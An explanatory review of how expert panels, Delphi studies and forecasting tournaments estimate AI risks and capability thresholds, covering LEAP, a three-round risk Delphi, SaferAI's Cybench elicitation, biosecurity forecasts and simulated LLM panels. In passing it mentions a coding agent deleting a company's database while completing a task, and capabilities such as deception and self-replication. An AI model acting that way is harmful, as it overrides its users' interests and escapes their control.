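The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys experts through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves, which began in June 2025. In total, 339 experts completed at least one wave. They included computer scientists, economists, people from the AI industry and policy specialists. The institute also surveys members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions.

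Panellists receive five or six forecasting questions about once a month and explain their answers in writing. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year's participation and can win prizes for accuracy. For many quantities, they estimate a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. This lets the researchers separate each expert's uncertainty from disagreement between experts, which is not possible with Schuett and colleagues' agreement scale. Across the first three waves, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for about half of the total variation.

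LEAP resembles a Delphi because the same people return, but it mostly asks them new questions.

| | Threshold survey | LEAP | Delphi study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same experts return | No | Yes, about monthly | Yes |
| Same questions return | No | Some, after months | Yes, in the next round |
| Experts see the group's answers before revising | No | Only if they read the published results | Yes, as part of the method |
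| Main purpose | To record views on policy | To track forecasts and score them | To improve or combine judgements |

Murphy and colleagues deliberately left out group deliberation. In an earlier forecasting project by the same institute, debate had generally failed to resolve disagreements.

The survey first repeated a question in its eighth wave, in April and May 2026, nine months after panellists had first answered it. Panellists forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale on which credit cards rank at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares only the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, so dropouts cannot explain changes in the averages. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters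 of the panellists stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

The gap between the two groups' averages fell from 0.36 to 0.17. In a Delphi, organisers might attribute this to feedback. Here, panellists could have read the first wave's results, but they had also seen nine months of AI progress, and the design cannot separate the two influences. News can also arrive during a wave. Three days before the eighth wave closed, the evaluation group METR published a result for a new Anthropic model that bore directly on one of the questions, so some panellists may have answered with that result in mind and others without it.

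LEAP also shows how organisers can introduce a shared error. Murphy and colleagues asked panellists to forecast the share of US working time that would involve generative AI, and told them as background that it had been 2%. A later version of the research behind that figure put the share at between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% by 2030. If the low starting figure pulled the forecasts down, it affected the whole panel, so comparing panellists' answers would not have corrected the error. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that giving panellists the same background information makes the forecasts less independent.

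Respondents can misread even precise questions. In the first wave, panellists had to forecast whether LEAP's own members would describe AI progress in 2030 as slow, moderate or rapid. An outside reader, titotal, argued in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that respondents had probably misread this long question. Someone who expects rapid progress but thinks many colleagues will call it moderate should give a lower figure for "rapid" than if asked about progress directly. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute then revised its report but maintained that the main findings were unaffected.

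LEAP's forecasts can eventually be scored against what happens. The median expert in LEAP's second wave gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance below 30% and another quarter put it above 81%, so one of these groups will score better than the other whatever happens.

Later waves included questions closer to capability thresholds. In May and June 2026, panellists forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. Two days after the wave closed, the US government ordered Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models closed to foreign nationals. The order did not count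 as restricting a first release because both models had already been released.

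## Multi-round expert panels on AI risk and governance

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round study that, unlike LEAP, asked a panel of 272 experts the same questions about AI risk in each round. The rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 (79%) completed all three.

The researchers invited 826 people directly or on colleagues' recommendations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other experts came through a public sign-up form and professional networks. To qualify, they needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. Many of them are among the paper's 188 authors, which may have given them a reason to finish the study.

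### What the experts rated

The study covered 24 risks, from fraud and loss of privacy to AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with people's. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points between five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For example, an expert who expected substantial harm but feared something worse might put 60 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and 10 on "catastrophic". A single rating of "substantial" would have left out the 10% chance of catastrophe.

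Experts gave one set of figures assuming that organisations and governments carry on as they are ("business as usual") and another assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures against AI risks. Harm counted as catastrophic if, for instance, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or ended democracy worldwide.

Experts also rated how vulnerable seven groups, such as AI users and developers, and 14 sectors of the economy were to each risk. For each group, they rated how responsible it was for addressing the risk. These questions had five-point scales and a "don't know" option. Saeri and colleagues do not report how many experts chose "don't know", and they describe no such option for severity. An expert with no idea how bad a risk would be might have put 20 points on each severity level, which would count as a 20% chance of catastrophe.

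Between rounds, panellists saw histograms of the group's ratings, the others' anonymous comments, and summaries written with the help of language models. An example in the supplement suggests that they received this feedback on severity only before the third round. Panellists could also reply to one another. After reading in a summary that some experts thought AI had no goals of its own, one panellist replied that a coding agent that deletes a company's database while completing a task is pursuing a goal in the sense that matters.

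### A 21.5% chance of catastrophe

The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual. The second column gives the number of experts who claimed expertise in each.

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1 to 5) | Mean chance of catastrophe within five years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
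| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities that could contribute to mass harm, such as designing weapons, deceiving people or self-replicating. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from these capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12% with pragmatic measures in place.

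The 21.5% includes catastrophes that kill fewer than a million people, such as a cyberattack that kills nobody but costs $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because, by some estimates, current damage already exceeds the lower figure. This left a gap in the scale, since a loss of $50 billion is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". Experts also differed about what to count. One asked whether to measure all the harm an AI system does or only the harm that wouldn't have happened without it.

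The figure is also of limited use for setting a capability threshold, because it covers many abilities at every level a model might reach by 2030, and the experts did not say at what level catastrophe becomes likely. The headline on the project's results page, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, states that 18 of the 24 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe. The paper describes the figures more carefully, stating that they "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

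### Where the experts disagreed

Saeri and colleagues found that experts disagreed most about the extremes of severity. The median severity scores were close to "substantial", but experts gave very different probabilities of catastrophe. They disagreed more about risks with no historical record, including dangerous capabilities and misalignment, than about risks such as cybercrime.

The confidence interval gives a rough idea of how far apart the experts' answers were. A 95% interval for a mean is about four standard errors wide, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers. The interval for dangerous capabilities is 9.5 points wide, so the standard error is about 2.4 points. If all 120 experts answered, the standard deviation was about 27 points, which is larger than the mean. If three-quarters of the experts had said 6% and a quarter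 had said 68%, the mean would be the same and the standard deviation almost the same. The real answers were surely less neatly divided, but "experts see a one in five chance" could be a poor description of what most of them think.

On vulnerability, the pattern was the reverse, with the most agreement at the ends of the scale. The panel reached consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable" but on only 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable". The rule for consensus explains part of this. It required at least 90% of the answers to be within one point of the median and, according to the methods section, more than 60% to be exactly on it. Because 5 is the highest answer, a median of 5 means that at least half of the experts chose it, which is already close to the required 60%. When the median is 3, the answers can be spread out on both sides.

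The supplement gives the second condition as more than 50%, and the chart captions leave it out. The clustered panel in the earlier example, with 52% of its answers on the median, would fail the rule in the methods section but pass the one in the supplement.

Experts generally assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Saeri and colleagues think better evidence could settle much of the disagreement about who is vulnerable, but not about who is responsible, which depends largely on values. One panellist, for example, compared AI to a knife and argued that holding the manufacturer responsible for stabbings would lead to blunt knives. The question about responsibility also combined who ought to act, who is able to act, and who contributes to the harm, and an expert could answer each of these differently.

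### Whether the panel converged

The published results do not show whether the experts' answers moved closer together between rounds. The paper and its supplement do not give the spread of answers for each round, and MIT's interactive *Severity & Concern* page presents severity by risk and scenario but not by round. Saeri and colleagues have put their data in a public archive, so other researchers could calculate the change in spread if the files list each round's answers separately.

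The comments show that some experts revised their answers. After further reflection, one raised their rating of governance bodies' responsibility to "highly responsible". Another raised their rating of AI users' vulnerability to "extremely vulnerable". Others wrote that they had read the comments and were keeping their ratings. The researchers selected these comments as illustrations, so they can't show how many experts changed their answers or in which direction ratings moved overall.

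Saeri and colleagues argue that repeated rounds reduce artificial disagreement, such as that caused by misunderstood definitions. That is plausible, but without first-round figures readers cannot tell whether it happened here. The study supports the narrower claim that experts who could read one another's reasons still disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. A single-round survey could have found this disagreement, but it could not have shown that the disagreement persisted after an exchange of reasons.

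It is also unclear whether the results include answers from the 58 experts who did not finish. The number of ratings per risk ranges from 34 to 163, which matches how many of the original 272 experts claimed expertise in each field, so the final figures may include earlier answers from people who had left. If so, dropouts could not have created a false impression of agreement, but the "final" answers would come from different rounds.

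### Pre-filled answers and self-chosen fields

On average, each expert claimed expertise in 8.4 of the 24 risks. Each risk required two severity distributions, 14 ratings of groups and 14 of sectors, so an expert who rated all their chosen risks made about 250 judgements on average. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's previous answers in the second and third rounds so that experts didn't have to enter everything again.

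Pre-filling probably kept more people on the panel, but it makes unchanged answers hard to interpret. An expert who reads the feedback, reconsiders a rating and keeps it leaves the same record as one who just scrolls past. Pre-filling may also have held back convergence, because only changing an answer took effort. Among experts who did make changes, however, Razaq and Altafini's model suggests that pre-filling helped convergence, because it showed them their latest answers rather than their first.

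Organisers could test the effect of pre-filling answers by doing it for a random half of the panel. An easier option would be to make experts tick a box to confirm each answer they keep, at least for the few questions that matter most.

Letting experts choose their fields is better justified, since Jolson and Rossow's panels improved only within their own fields. But people often study a risk because they worry about it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts may have been especially concerned about the risks they rated. Some also defined their expertise broadly, with 60% claiming to know about transparency in AI systems and 57% about governance failures.

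The ranking of risks therefore compares different groups of experts as well as different risks. The clearest case is environmental harm, which at most 34 experts rated, the fewest for any risk. It was still one of only five risks whose estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% after pragmatic measures. Its estimate of 12% was the same as for dangerous capabilities, which up to 120 experts rated. These figures don't show whether the experts who didn't rate environmental harm would have agreed.

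All the experts, whatever their field, were asked to choose the three risks that concerned them most. Of these experts, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks and 21.6% included dangerous capabilities. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but only 20th for severity. Specialists may know that overreliance is less harmful than it seems to outsiders, or the severity scale may not capture what worries people about it. Organisers could at least check whether specialists give higher ratings than everyone else by having each expert rate two or three randomly chosen risks from outside their field.

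### A policy Delphi on European AI rules

In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a policy Delphi, Turoff's variant for drawing out opposing views, to ask how Europe should govern AI. They invited 203 experts and received 22 responses in the first round, in April and May 2024, and 19 in the second. Of the 29 people who took part, only 12 answered both rounds. Two respondents in the first round and one in the second worked in industry.

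In the second round, the researchers mostly asked new questions about specific policies. They mentioned some general findings from the first round but did not show the panel the full results or ask anyone to revise an answer, and they let new experts join. They made these choices to collect as many views as possible. The study is closer to two linked single-round surveys than to a classical Delphi, and it cannot show whether the experts' views converged.

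Experts rated the probability and the desirability of each development separately. This is the study's most useful feature for work on thresholds, because an ordinary agreement scale would have mixed the experts' hopes with their forecasts. One statement was that safety concerns would severely restrict the development and deployment of larger, more capable models within a few years. Nearly half of the experts thought this desirable, but only about one in ten thought it likely. Similarly, 86% thought strong global AI governance by the end of the decade was desirable, but just over a quarter thought it likely.

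The statement about restricting models also shows how counting neutral answers can inflate consensus. Ojanen and colleagues added the shares of the two most popular neighbouring answers, here "neutral" and "unlikely" at 41% each. They describe the 82% total as high consensus, although half of these experts had not taken a side.

Comments helped explain other odd results. Several experts wrote that citizens should have a say in governing AI, yet the panel ranked citizen participation last among the priorities it was given. The experts had also complained that ranking forced them to separate options they considered equal, so the researchers dropped that format in the second round. Ojanen and colleagues had expected more disagreement than they found. They suspect that the panel may have had more faith in regulation because few respondents came from industry.

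### A real-time Delphi on governing AGI

The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, ran its Delphi study on AGI governance without rounds. In its invitation, *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), it told participants that they could return as often as they liked before the deadline to read other people's views and edit their own. They did not have to answer every question.

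According to the Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), 338 people from 65 countries signed in to the study between 15 November and 31 December 2023, and 229 of them answered at least one question. The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026) describes the study as a survey of 335 people, which must include many who signed in but answered no questions.

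Participants rated five models for governing AGI worldwide, and none had clear support. The most popular was a body of governments, companies and other interested parties that would use narrow AI systems to carry out its rules. Of the 179 people who rated it, 90 expected its effectiveness to be high or very high. The least popular, a UN agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI, received 78 such ratings out of 190.

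Detailed requirements attracted more support. On a scale up to 10, 70% of respondents gave a 9 or 10 to having both people and automatic systems able to turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, and 60% did so for making AGI respect Asimov's three laws of robotics. One participant objected that Asimov had invented the laws as a plot device and repeatedly showed them failing. In a Delphi with rounds, everyone would have received that comment before rating the item again, whereas in a real-time Delphi, people who had already answered would see it only if they came back.

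The same flexibility makes convergence difficult to measure, because early participants see fewer comments than late ones. Organisers would have to keep and compare each person's first and last answers.

Another participant admitted to giving one requirement a 10 partly to make people more likely to discuss it. Others may have done the same without mentioning it. Any survey that might influence policy carries this risk, and seeing the running results could make it easier for participants to know which scores to push up.

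### Four months of argument about existential risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, gave participants more time to persuade one another. It took 80 superforecasters and 89 experts through four stages of forecasting and discussion. It rewarded accurate forecasts and, to encourage persuasion, written reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

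The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about long-run threats from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. In the medical Delphis, by contrast, panellists typically changed about half of their scores after one round of feedback. However, most of those changes were small, and the scores rated how important an outcome was. The tournament asked about the survival of humanity, on which many participants probably had settled opinions.

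The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group in April and May 2023. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it worked to find the sources of their disagreement. They came closest on a very broad question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. The sceptics' median probability was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether the danger is ten years away or 500, and a regulator choosing a threshold needs to know the timing.

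*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But both groups underestimated progress in AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters underestimated it more, and language models scored much higher than expected on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and reading comprehension (QuALITY).

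The two groups shared this error, so they could not have corrected it by moving towards each other. A government that had relied on either group to predict when models would reach a capability threshold might have prepared its safeguards too late. It would have done better to rely on the experts for these AI questions, even though the groups tied overall. That doesn't show that the experts are also right about extinction, since predicting a test score three years ahead is a very different task.

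The tournament's estimates for AI catastrophe by 2030 were also far below those in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, who cite a range of 0.01% to 0.35% from such tournaments. Much of the gap comes from the definitions of catastrophe. The tournament's definition required about 800 million deaths, while the Delphi's required a million deaths or any of several other kinds of harm. But Saeri and colleagues note that specialists also tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

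### How quickly the answers age

All of these studies came out months after the experts gave their views. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

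At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months. The last column of the table shows how much they would grow during each study if it ran today and took the same amount of time. AI progressed more slowly during some of these studies, so the column does not show the actual growth at the time.

| Study | Answers collected | Published | Months from first answers to publication | Growth at METR's rate |
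|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Project, real-time Delphi | Nov–Dec 2023 | April 2024 | 5 | 2.6 times |
| Saeri and colleagues, three rounds | Sept–Nov 2025 | June 2026 | 9 | 5.7 times |
| Persuasion Tournament, four stages | June–Oct 2022 | July 2023 | 13 | 12 times |
| Ojanen and colleagues, two rounds | April to mid-2024 | December 2025 | 20 | 47 times |
| Schuett and colleagues, single round | Sept–Oct 2024 | 2025 | 4 to 15 | 2.2 to 18 times |

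Extra rounds cause little of the delay. Saeri and colleagues needed about two extra months for their second and third rounds, and another seven months passed between the last round and publication. At METR's rate, time horizons would grow by about half in those two months and nearly fourfold in the seven. The single-round survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues took two years to appear in a journal. Organisers who want current answers would therefore gain more by publishing quickly than by giving up a second round, and a Delphi team could release its first-round results while the panel is still working.

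Time horizons are only a rough guide to how quickly expert opinion goes out of date. They provide little information about biology, and a view about who should set thresholds can stay relevant through several generations of models. Forecasts of model capabilities and government responses go out of date sooner. In their December 2025 paper, Ojanen and colleagues counted the lack of safety restrictions on large models among the findings that events had since confirmed. About six months later, the US government ordered Anthropic to close two of its models to foreign nationals.

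In comments that Saeri and colleagues collected in late 2025, one expert justified a high chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI with what they called a conservative estimate that by 2030 models would reliably complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours. By November 2026, METR had measured time horizons of up to 27 hours at a 50% success rate. If these horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will pass 40 hours in about two months and 80 hours in less than six. The expert's milestone may take longer because it requires reliable completion, but a panel answering today would probably expect it well before 2030.

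## Panels that link measured AI capabilities to risk

Some expert panels estimate how much more likely a particular harm becomes if a model passes a given test. Their answers form a curve relating test results to risk, which is the closest that expert panels have come to the evidence needed to set a capability threshold. These estimates stay useful for longer than forecasts of when AI will reach some ability, which stop being useful once the ability arrives.

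*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, draws such curves. The researchers choose about five tasks of increasing difficulty from an existing test of AI models. For each task, experts assume that it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve, and estimate how likely an attacker with that model would be to complete one step of an attack. The experts have to infer what else such a model could do beyond the skill the task requires.

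### A pilot on cyberattacks

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to link benchmark results to risk in a two-hour online workshop that followed the IDEA protocol. They used Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The experts considered five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. They estimated the chance that a criminal group attacking a large company would succeed in creating and installing malicious software. The organisers told them that the chance without AI was 25%, an estimate professional forecasters had produced for another study.

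Nine of the 20 invited experts attended. Two left after an hour and seven answered every question, but Murray and colleagues excluded two of those seven because they had misread the question. The results for the three hardest puzzles therefore come from five people.

The experts worked in two groups. For each puzzle they gave a private estimate, saw their own group's estimates, discussed them for five minutes and answered again. The paper's appendix lists both sets of answers, so readers can calculate how the spread changed. The table gives the final averages and the standard deviations before and after discussion, in percentage points.

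| Fastest human solution | Final mean, all | Final mean, group A | Final mean, group B | Standard deviation before | Standard deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28% | 28% | 27% | 17.9 | 1.7 |
| 42 minutes | 36% | 42% | 28% | 10.4 | 8.1 |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 35% | 39% | 30% | 8.9 | 6.8 |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 48% | 58% | 33% | 12.4 | 14.0 |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 58% | 72% | 38% | 18.2 | 18.6 |

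Answers moved closer together on the three easier puzzles but slightly further apart on the two hardest. The standard deviation fell sharply on the easiest puzzle, mostly because one expert changed their answer from 75% to 30%. Without that expert, it would have fallen only from 3.7 to 1.5.

On the hardest puzzles, answers converged within each group but not across the whole panel. For the four-hour puzzle, group A's answers went from 40, 55 and 60% to 55, 60 and 60%, and group B's went from 32 and 35% to 33% each. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. If the organisers had run only one group, they would have seen close agreement and not known that other experts, given the same material, would reach a different answer.

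The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought the puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about real attacks, which involve many connected problems. It also thought few criminals would know how to use a model well. Neither group had a chance to respond to the other's argument. A third round could have shared each group's reasons with the other and shown whether the gap was due to the chance makeup of the groups.

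Murray and colleagues summarise the results as a rise from 25% to between 30% and 35% with the models of the time, and to between 40% and 65% with a model that saturates Cybench (can solve nearly all of it). The second range does not show the split among the panellists, whose final answers for the hardest puzzle were 38, 38, 70, 70 and 75%. The mean was 58%, but no panellist gave an answer close to it.

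Comparing answers before and after discussion probably understates how much the experts influenced one another. One member of group B said the earlier discussions had influenced even their *first* estimate on the last puzzle, by persuading them to think less about how hard a puzzle was and more about whether it resembled a real network. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate each time because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Others asked how well defended the company was, how long the attackers had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or only once. Two experts who agree about AI could still give different estimates if they made different assumptions about these points.

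Models have improved greatly since the workshop. The models Murray and colleagues used for comparison could reliably solve most puzzles that had taken the fastest team up to about half an hour. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% to 60% of Cybench. METR's time horizons reached 27 hours in November 2026. They come from different tasks and use a different measure of human time, but they suggest that models like those in the pilot's most advanced scenario now exist.

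### Ten risk factors and nine experts

The pilot covered a single step of one attack. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, asked a panel about ten factors in a scenario in which criminals hold a smaller company's data to ransom. The factors included the number of criminal groups, the number of attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success at several steps, and the cost of a successful attack. Nine of the 43 experts they approached agreed to take part.

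In each round, experts gave 50 sets of estimates, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability. Each set included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the experts' confidence that the true value lay between those two. Between the two rounds, the experts discussed the results in a workshop run by superforecasters.

Experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder, while disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. Murray and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so experts who expect AI to help a lot all give estimates near that limit, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The pilot's answers were all probabilities, but they spread out on the hardest puzzles, so the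 limit may matter less when estimates are well below it.

The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average. The correlation between distance and width varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, with an average of 0.38, so some experts apparently treated disagreement as a reason for doubt much more than others did. This doesn't show who was right, since an expert far from the average may have good reason to be confident.

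The size of the task may have caused some errors. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the value without AI, and another gave the same estimate for every level of ability. Fewer questions, with more time for each, might have produced better answers.

### Epidemic risk and a test that AI passed early

The Forecasting Research Institute applied the same kind of conditional question to biology in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. In that study, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimated 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about what has gone wrong in laboratory experiments.

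The institute's summaries report one set of estimates and mention no feedback or revision, so the study is best treated as a single-round survey.

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top team until after 2030. The institute then tested existing models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey. On the full test, o3 scored 43.8%, while virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, according to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*. The institute thought AI had probably also reached another ability in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about biological risk.

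Most of the panel shared this error, so a second round would probably not have corrected it. Testing the models did.

The early result also makes the 1.5% estimate harder to interpret. Someone who expects AI to pass a virology test in 2032 may imagine a model that is also far better than today's at many other things. The estimate may be too high for a model that passes sooner without those other abilities. Organisers could reduce this problem by describing the model's other abilities in the question, or by asking again once a real model has passed.

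### What experts did when the facts arrived

A later survey by the same institute came close to doing this. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result of a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 novices spent up to eight weeks on laboratory tasks related to making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use AI models from mid-2025.

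The AI models helped much less than the forecasters expected. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete all three core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Virologists were the least accurate, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%, while superforecasters' medians were 8% and 16%. The ranking is uncertain because there were only 17 virologists, but it suggests that specialists in a hazard may not be the best judges of how much AI helps a beginner.

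*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as people without it. The plausible range runs from 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the trial does not rule out a benefit. Still, models that beat virologists on a written test gave novices at most modest help in a laboratory. This supports the pilot's group B, which doubted that success at puzzles would carry over to practice, although the trial was in a different field and used models that are now well over a year old.

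Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, having seen the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Their estimates of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 changed little. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues also asked how large the risk would be if future trials found various success rates, and the forecasters' answers to these questions were much closer together than in the first survey.

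As in the RAND experiment that added facts to the group's statistics, the forecasters received the trial's results and the group's statistics at the same time, so nobody can tell which made their forecasts converge. The small fall in the median is also hard to interpret because 12 of the 77 forecasters dropped out. A footnote gives the first-round median as 0.2% among all 77 and 0.3% among the 65 who returned, although the main text gives 0.3% for the full group. If the footnote is right, losing those 12 people shifted the first-round median by as much as it later fell.

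### An industry consensus without a count

AI companies have already adopted thresholds for biological risk without a published survey or Delphi study. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds*, a brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on one of them. A model crosses this threshold when it significantly helps people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources available to them.

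The brief cites discussions among the Forum's member companies and experts from universities, industry and government. It doesn't report how many people took part, what question they answered or how many disagreed. Its other evidence is that six companies' safety frameworks contained similar wording as of May 2025. Readers can check this similarity, but it is weaker evidence than six independent judgements because companies can read one another's frameworks before writing their own.

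The thresholds can also differ despite their similar wording. The Forum acknowledges that companies describe the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" and that none of these words has an agreed meaning. The companies also measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compared its models with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic with online resources from 2023, and Amazon with whatever else is publicly available now.

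Suppose, for illustration, that 4% of novices could complete a laboratory task with the tools of 2021, 6% with those of 2023 and 12% with today's, and that a new model raises the figure to 20%. The uplift is 16, 14 or 8 percentage points, depending on the baseline. If "significant" meant ten points, the companies using the 2021 and 2023 baselines would have to add safeguards and the company using today's would not, although all three had accepted the same wording.

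A single-round survey could have exposed this by asking each expert for a number, such as the smallest increase in novices' success that should count as significant. A Delphi could then have sent the answers back to the experts with reasons. The Forum suggests that companies try to agree on what "significant" means. Until they do, the consensus covers which kind of ability to watch and whom it might help, but not how much help counts as significant.

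### Language models as panellists

Human panels are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to simulate them. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave one language model five roles, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. The simulated panellists received the same evidence and went through a Delphi, with another instance of the model as facilitator. Repeating SaferAI's pilot with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

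Lorenz and Fritz checked the panel's accuracy by removing one AI system's score from the published results of a cybersecurity test and asking the panel to estimate it from the other systems' scores and descriptions. Across three tests and two leading models, the correlation between estimates and real scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. The average error was about five percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 when the average of the other scores was used as the estimate.

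These results come from a single round of answers, so they do not show that the Delphi procedure improved anything. The highest correlations are partly due to easy distinctions between types of task. One of the tests, BountyBench, covers finding, exploiting and repairing software flaws, and AI systems are much better at repairing flaws than at finding them. Within each type of task, the average correlation was 0.71. Estimating a missing score from a table of similar scores is also much easier than estimating how many criminals would use a new model, because no such table exists for criminal use.

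For questions without known answers, Lorenz and Fritz compared the simulated panels with human ones. On the pilot's questions, GPT-5.1 was on average 5 percentage points from group A, while the two human groups were 16.6 points from each other. Agreement with group A supports the model only if there is a reason to treat group A as the standard, because a panel that agrees closely with one group has to disagree with the other.

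The panels differed most in their estimates of quantities with no upper limit. For the most capable AI in the ransom scenario, the human experts' median was 30 criminal groups making 400 attempts each, or about 12,000 attempts a year. GPT-5.1's estimates imply about 8,400, and those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 about 157,500. Each panel gave similar reasons why the number of attackers could not grow without limit, so their reasons do not explain the large gap between the figures. Murray and colleagues had found a similar pattern with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average but whose estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower.

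### An ambiguous question about ransoms

On one question, which asked for the average ransom from successful attacks, the simulated panels' estimates were far below the human experts' from the start. Lorenz and Fritz traced the gap to how the panellists used two figures in the briefing sheet, which stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five simulated panellists in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average when victims who pay nothing count as zero.

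The organisers intended the first reading, but the second fits the wording at least as well. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that they meant the amount paid by victims who pay, every simulated panellist started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1 then stayed close to the human median at every level of AI ability, but Claude Opus 4.1 still gave a figure 1.7 times as high at the top level.

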